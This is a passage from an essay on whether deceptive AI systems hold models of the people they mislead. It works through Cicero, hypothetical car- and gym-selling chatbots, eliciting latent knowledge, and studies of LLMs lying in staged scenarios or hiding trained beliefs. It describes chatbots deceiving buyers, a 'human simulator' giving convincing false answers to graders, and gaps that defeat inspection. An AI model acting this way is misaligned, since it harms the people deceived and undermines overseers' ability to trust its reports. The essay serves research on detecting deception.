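The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who knows he is lying may sweat or flare his nostrils, and he has to keep both the truth and his story in mind. If the man selling the damaged car has convinced himself that a garage repaired it, he has no lie to give away.

Critics question both advantages. Body language is largely unconscious, so the truth might show in the seller's face even if he is no longer aware of it. And if he has to suppress the truth and then invent a story to replace it, this may take more effort than an ordinary lie.

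The division Trivers describes also concerns knowledge of the truth, not of the target. The self-deceived seller is no longer aware of what happened to the car, but he can still judge whether a buyer has looked underneath it. The part of Cicero that writes messages is closer to the opposite case, since it receives Cicero's current plan but not the planner's predictions about other players. Checking whether the part that speaks believes its own words could completely clear the seller of deception, and could also clear Cicero if its plan changed after it sent the message.

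Perhaps the seller came to believe the repair story, and not that the car was never damaged, because some part of him had worked out that the repair story convinces more buyers. Some philosophers think that self-deceivers mislead themselves intentionally, and many of them believe that the truth remains somewhere in the self-deceiver's mind. Others think that desires and anxieties bias people's judgement without any intention to deceive. If they are right, natural selection could have favoured biases that happen to convince others, just as it favoured the firefly's glow. The seller could then benefit from his bias without having predicted anyone's reaction.

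### Where does the system end?

The obvious reply is that the system still has the knowledge when it is divided between parts. Cicero contains an explicit model of the other players, because anyone with the code can run the planner and see the moves it predicts for them. Researchers who examined only the part that writes messages might find Cicero's intended moves but would miss the predictions those moves were based on.

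This reply works for Cicero because its parts operate together and its designers know what each one does. If a division between parts arose during training, nobody would have a diagram showing which part to examine.

This reply works even less well if the parts are separate in time. Suppose a company tries ten sales scripts on the public, records which one sells most, and has a chatbot read that one aloud. The company's knowledge of buyers is in a spreadsheet, and the chatbot would mislead people just as well if somebody deleted the spreadsheet. We could say the two form one system that contains a target model, but anyone who examined the chatbot would find only the script. Training can have a similar effect, because the ratings that shaped a chatbot's habits may contain information about people that the chatbot doesn't keep. So the reply helps an inspector only if the part with the knowledge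 still exists and the inspector has access to it.

### A chess program that wants its queen out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a chess programmer criticise a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because opponents could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But Dennett points out that the program contained nothing roughly equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

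A simple rule could have this effect. Suppose a program always makes the move that most increases the number of squares the moved piece can reach. After both players have moved their king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. One of its moves would raise that to 15, a gain of 11, while no other piece can gain more than 4. So the program brings out its queen, although the rule doesn't mention queens.

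A deceiver's knowledge of people could work in the same way. Computer scientists distinguish *declarative* knowledge, which a program stores as statements, from *procedural* knowledge, which is contained in its rules for doing things. Suppose a chatbot has a rule to answer long messages with flattery. If lonely people write longer messages and are more likely to believe flattery, we could say the chatbot thinks lonely people will believe its flattery. This would describe its behavior well, even if nothing in it represents loneliness or belief.

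One reply is that an observer can still recover such knowledge from behaviour. The rival programmer learned about the queen by watching the program play, and the extraction procedure for world models similarly recovers them from an agent's choices. But the recovered knowledge may be accurate only in familiar conditions. If a bishop could gain more squares than the queen, the chess program would move the bishop, and anyone who thought it wanted its queen out would be surprised. Similarly, the chatbot would not flatter a lonely person who wrote short messages.

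The program in Dennett's example also has to represent some things explicitly, such as where its queen is and which squares are free, in order to apply its rule. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that beliefs are relations to representations in the mind, was unimpressed by examples like this. A deceiver might similarly have no stored prediction that saying "no damage" will fail with a certain buyer, but have an explicit record that she has looked underneath the car. That record might be enough for someone who wanted to know what information the deceiver had about its target.

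### When no single part matches the description

Two researchers writing on an AI safety forum discuss how descriptions like "it thinks she doesn't know" might relate to what a neural network computes. Suppose a chatbot sells the damaged car and behaves as if it knew which buyers were aware of the damage. Their account allows for at least four possibilities:

1. **One variable.** Researchers have found a direction in some language models' internal activity that reliably makes them refuse a request. If the chatbot had a similar direction for "this buyer knows about the damage", a single probe might be enough to read it.
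2. **A combination.** The chatbot might separately represent whether the buyer has been near the car, whether she looked underneath and whether she would recognise damage. Researchers would then have to find out how it puts these together. The lookback mechanism, which combines stored labels when a question calls for them, is a fairly simple case.
3. **Several copies.** The network might store the information in three slightly different forms and use a different one depending on how the buyer phrases her question. Deleting one copy might change nothing, which could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the chatbot doesn't use the information.
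4. **Nothing smaller than the whole.** The chatbot's apparent knowledge might result from so many small interactions that nobody could predict its behaviour without running the entire network.

This last possibility might lead to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In his well-known example, a visitor sees a university's colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. He has already seen it, because the university is the way those places are organised. The two researchers suggest that looking for the part of a network that contains a belief or a deception might be a similar mistake.

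A commenter objected that this was too strong. Some mental descriptions, such as a decision to refuse, seem to match something specific inside language models. Even if a description matched only the network as a whole, there would still be a computation behind it. Researchers could make progress by narrowing down where that computation happens, even if only to one half of the network. The commenter also thought researchers could study particular mental states without first working out how all such states relate to computations.

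One of the researchers answered that they didn't really disagree. He accepted that simple matches may exist for some of the states that matter, and that some of the essay's wording may have been overconfident. He was only challenging the assumption that every such state will have one. His co-author added that even if all the important states have simple matches, the tools to find them may not be developed before AI systems can carry out a deceptive plan.

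The commenter seems right that the search is worthwhile. Probes have already found some information about users inside language models, but that doesn't guarantee they can find a buyer's beliefs about a car. The same few categories of age and gender recur across a huge number of conversations, whereas a buyer could believe almost anything about a car and have learned it in countless ways. A network is unlikely to have a ready-made variable for each of these beliefs, so a combination seems more likely.

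### Telling the possibilities apart

Researchers can narrow this down by testing whether a deceiver adapts when its target's beliefs change in an unfamiliar way, and whether it can use what it knows about the target for another purpose. The car-selling chatbot can illustrate both tests. It normally says "no damage" but tells the repair story to buyers who say they have looked underneath.

To test adaptation, the researchers need a buyer who knows about the damage for a reason the chatbot hasn't encountered before. One buyer hasn't seen the car but mentions that her neighbour used to own it and drove it into a ditch. A chatbot that works out what she knows should tell her the repair story, whereas one with a rule about looking underneath the car will tell her there is no damage.

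The researchers should also try a buyer whose neighbour drove a *different* car into a ditch. The accident has no bearing on the car for sale, so "no damage" is still the better lie. If the chatbot tells her the repair story too, it is probably reacting to the mention of an accident. A chatbot that chose between the two lies at random would get both buyers right a quarter of the time. With ten different pairs, it would get them all right about once in a million attempts.

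Even a perfect score would not prove that the chatbot has an explicit model, since it might have a very broad set of rules. A failure would not prove that it lacks one either, since its model of the buyer might be wrong about what neighbours tell each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues show Cicero adapting in a similar way. Cicero, again playing France, had just suggested a truce to England. If England agreed, the planner predicted an 85% chance that it would retreat, and Cicero withdrew too. If England sent a hostile reply, the planner predicted about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero attacked first. If England agreed but asked Cicero to abandon two important territories, Cicero pulled back its fleet and left its armies in place. But players have conversations like these all the time, so this is little evidence of how Cicero would handle an unfamiliar situation.

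To test reuse, the researchers could ask the chatbot to correct a buyer's false belief, letting it send only one of two documents: an old photograph of the damage, or a letter from the garage saying that it has never worked on the car. One buyer's brother told her that the car was never damaged, so she needs the photograph. Another buyer's brother told her that the garage repaired the damage. She already knows what the photograph shows, so she needs the letter. The false beliefs come from the brothers because the chatbot could otherwise learn to match each document to the lie it had told.

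These are the results we would expect from four versions of the chatbot:

| How the chatbot chooses its lie | Neighbour crashed this car | Neighbour crashed another car | Chooses the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what the buyer knows, for any task | "It was repaired" | "No damage" | Usually |
| Works out what the buyer knows, but only for selling | "It was repaired" | "No damage" | By chance |
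| Reacts to buyers who say they looked underneath | "No damage" | "No damage" | By chance |
| Reacts to any mention of an accident | "It was repaired" | "It was repaired" | By chance |

The second version has the knowledge but can't use it to help anyone. The autistic participants who passed a deception task but couldn't say where their opponent would look may have been in a similar position.

Cicero already uses its predictions both to choose moves and to screen messages. Its designers could probably get it to correct people too. If the filter scored messages by how well *England* would do after reading them, it would favour those that warned England of an attack.

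A chatbot that passes both tests may still have learned to deceive people separately from learning to correct them. To find out whether it uses the same information for both, researchers would have to change that information inside the network and see whether the lie and the choice of document change together. The behavioural tests also can't show whether a model is in one part of the network or spread across all of it, because both could produce the same answers.

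## Is the model inside a deceiver honest, and could anyone confirm it?

If researchers find a part of a chatbot that predicts its target, that part could still be wrong about what an inspector most wants to know. The cheating shopkeeper needs a reliable ledger to order stock, but he has no reason to notice a mistake that never affects an order. A deceiver's model of its target could likewise contain mistakes that never affect the deception.

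### A prediction that is right for the wrong reason

Suppose a chatbot sells gym memberships that cost £10 for the first month and £40 for each of the next eleven, with no early cancellation. In the chatbot's model, customers who ask only about the first month will sign because they think they can cancel at any time. These customers all sign, but they do so because they think the contract ends after a month. The chatbot's predictions are perfect, and no number of sales will correct its mistake, because customers sign under either belief.

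The mistake matters to anyone who wants to protect the customers. An inspector who trusted the model might warn a customer that she can't cancel early. If she thinks she is buying one month, that sounds reasonable, so she signs anyway. She probably wouldn't have signed if the inspector had told her that the contract lasts a year.

A mistaken model can also lead the chatbot to cause false beliefs it didn't foresee. Suppose it thinks a customer believes she can cancel and, to strengthen that belief, tells her that plenty of people leave after a month. She actually thinks the contract ends automatically after a month, and she takes the remark as confirmation. If she had believed what the chatbot expected, she might have tried to cancel and discovered the terms. Instead she does nothing, and learns from her bank statement that the contract didn't end.

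On the traditional definition, the chatbot hasn't deceived her about the length of the contract, because it was trying to make her believe something else. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it probably has, because it acted to get her signature and didn't share her false belief. Either way, an inspector who used the chatbot's model to list the false beliefs it had caused would miss this one.

### Accurate only where it counts

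Something similar happens in neural networks that predict the motion of planets or moves in board games. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law, which gives the force from two masses and the distance between them.

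The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five formulas, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance.

They also tested networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. These networks nearly always proposed legal moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

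These experiments measure what a network readily learns next, so they give only indirect evidence of what it already contains. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the reason for the failure with gravity was still unclear. A language model that has read thousands of complaints about gym contracts may also understand customers better than the network in these experiments understood gravity.

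We have a theoretical reason to expect such gaps in systems that plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that two different models of the world can serve a planner equally well if they give the same values for the plans it considers. The gym chatbot's mistaken model is as good as a correct one for choosing among its usual sales pitches.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examined MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The model was more accurate about sequences of actions that MuZero was likely to choose than about other sequences. If deceivers are similar, a chatbot that never tells customers how long the contract lasts may be bad at predicting what they would do if they knew.

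### This customer or customers in general?

A model can also be accurate about customers in general without being accurate about a particular customer. If 80% of customers think the contract ends after a month, a chatbot that attributes this belief to everyone will be right about 80% of them, but it can't tell any two apart.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict individuals. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own on 164 measures. Accuracy is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. The correlation between predicted and actual answers measures how well the predictions distinguish people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones.

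| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. The 500 answers made the language model slightly better at telling people apart but barely brought its predictions closer to what those people said. Other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, also performed modestly at best.

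Two of the studies, including one on fees and surcharges, used questions with objectively correct answers. The simulated people tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the real people. A gym chatbot with this fault would assume that its customers knew about the eleven later payments.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked four older language models to fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer of a set of Facebook posts. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than with no information about the writer. Predictions often stayed near the middle even for people with very high or low scores, so a model can have a low average error simply because most people are near the middle. GPT-4 was better at expressing a personality when the researchers gave it the person's scores, so much of its difficulty may have been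 in working out the scores from the posts.

In both studies the researchers asked for an imitation, and a language model may hold information about a person that its imitation doesn't show. Still, the results fit Holmov and colleagues' estimate that only about a fifth of a language model's internal representation of its user was specific to that user.

### What it knows or what a human would accept

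If people grade a chatbot's answers, its training also rewards it for being accurate about the graders. This makes it harder to learn what a system knows by asking it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera would show under a given plan, and people approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. In one plan, a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict the picture correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the camera will be wrong.

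The obvious remedy is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two different ways of answering would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They disagree only when something has happened that people can't detect. If the robber has fooled the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

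The human simulator needs a model of how people reason to do this, and the better that model is, the more convincing its false answers will be. So finding an accurate model of the user inside a chatbot doesn't show that its answers are truthful, since the chatbot may be using that model to make false answers convincing.

Training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers and are wrong about 20 of the questions. A system that always gave the true answer would agree with them 980 times, while one that imitated them would agree every time.

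A question about a target's beliefs involves two people to model, the target and the grader. Suppose an inspector asks the gym chatbot what a customer thinks she is signing. A direct translator would report the belief that the chatbot attributes to the customer, which is that she can cancel at any time. A human simulator would report what the grader would conclude from the conversation. If the customer ended it with "All clear, thanks", the grader may think she understood the contract, so the human simulator would say that she did. The direct translator's answer is honest, but in the gym example the chatbot is wrong about what the customer believes, so the answer is wrong too.

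### Can training make the answers honest?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. For a capable enough system with enough information, truthful and honest answers are the same, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to produce honesty.

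They then prove two discouraging results. If whoever evaluates the answers makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator.

The second result doesn't show how likely this is. It also applies only to training that selects systems by performance alone, so it doesn't rule out a method that favours honest systems on other grounds, such as their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues don't offer such a method.

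One suggestion was to reward answers that depend on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the system uses its internal state like a die to choose between stories a person would find plausible. Its answers would depend on that state without revealing what the system had worked out.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it after training to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate to an evaluator better than any used in its training, so whether this works again depends on how the model generalises.

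*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a language model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tests how much of that belief a single question can recover. For the best language models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. For weak models, the stated probability was a much worse summary. But a chatbot that has learned to mislead whoever asks might not report its beliefs as accurately.

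*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers ask a language model how likely a claim is to be true, and separately have it choose an action. If the action helps them predict whether the claim is true even when they know the stated probability, the language model's choices reflect information that its statement left out.

For example, suppose the gym chatbot says that each of 100 customers has a 50% chance of believing the contract ends after a month. It gives 60 of them one sales pitch and the other 40 a different one. Interviews before the pitches show that 45 of the 60 had this belief, compared with 5 of the 40. Half of the customers had it, so the stated probability was right on average. But 75% of those given the first pitch had the belief, compared with 12.5% of those given the second, and the chatbot's answers didn't reveal this difference.

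### Comparing the model with the person

To confirm that a target model is accurate, someone would have to compare its predictions with what people believe, and measure those beliefs without relying on the chatbot or on whether people signed. For example, somebody unconnected with the gym could ask each customer, just after she decides whether to sign, how much the membership would cost in the second month, and give her £5 for the right answer. Asking earlier might prompt her to reread the contract.

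The researchers would also need to add customers who understand the contract but sign because they want a whole year, and customers who misunderstand it but refuse because the gym is too far away. Otherwise, a probe that detects only whether a customer is going to sign could appear to detect her belief. Suppose 100 customers misunderstand the contract and 90 of them sign, while 100 understand it and 10 sign. The probe would appear to identify a customer's belief correctly 90% of the time. If half of each group signed, it would be right only 50% of the time.

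A probe that passed would still have to be more accurate than a guess based on the typical customer. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare predictions with new answers from the people they are meant to represent, because a plausible answer may not be the one a person would give.

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a scoring method that allows for this by dividing a prediction's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. But a high score doesn't show that a system models individuals. As Peng and colleagues point out, an earlier study using the same group of people reported 88% without checking how well demographic facts alone would have predicted the answers.

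### Finding a deceiver to test

The comparison also requires a system that is definitely deceiving somebody, and clear examples are hard to find. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't call a case strategic deception without making claims about what the system believes and wants. They say it is difficult to tell a strategy from a reflex, and they also describe problems with the usual way of getting a language model to deceive, which is to put it in a made-up situation.

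In one such test, a language model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to him, but it described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written prompts like this, it very often guessed AI researchers. It may therefore not have been trying to fool anyone. Even if researchers found a representation of the President's beliefs, they couldn't compare it with a real person's beliefs, because he is a character in a story.

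A prompt can also change what the system believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about itself may really have changed, in which case its false answers weren't lies. Similarly, if researchers told the gym chatbot that its customers were gullible, they might be supplying its target model themselves.

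In another test, a user said a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. It is hard to count this as an attempt to make him believe the answer.

Researchers can look for cases where a language model writes out a plan to deceive before acting on it. Smith and colleagues consider this good evidence for current systems, but this method misses any deception that a system doesn't put into words.

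Researchers can also train a language model to hold a known belief. Smith and colleagues mention models trained to believe that their user is a particular gender and not to reveal this, although it still affects their behavior. This comes close to a hidden target model with known contents. But gender is a trait of the user, not one of the user's beliefs, and the researchers would have to confirm that the training had worked, which requires the kind of method they are trying to test.

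Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying systems that act as well as talk, because their actions can contradict their words. If the gym chatbot told a customer that she could leave whenever she liked, then arranged eleven more payments that she couldn't cancel, that would be good evidence that it knew the terms of the contract, but much weaker evidence that it knew what she thought the terms were.
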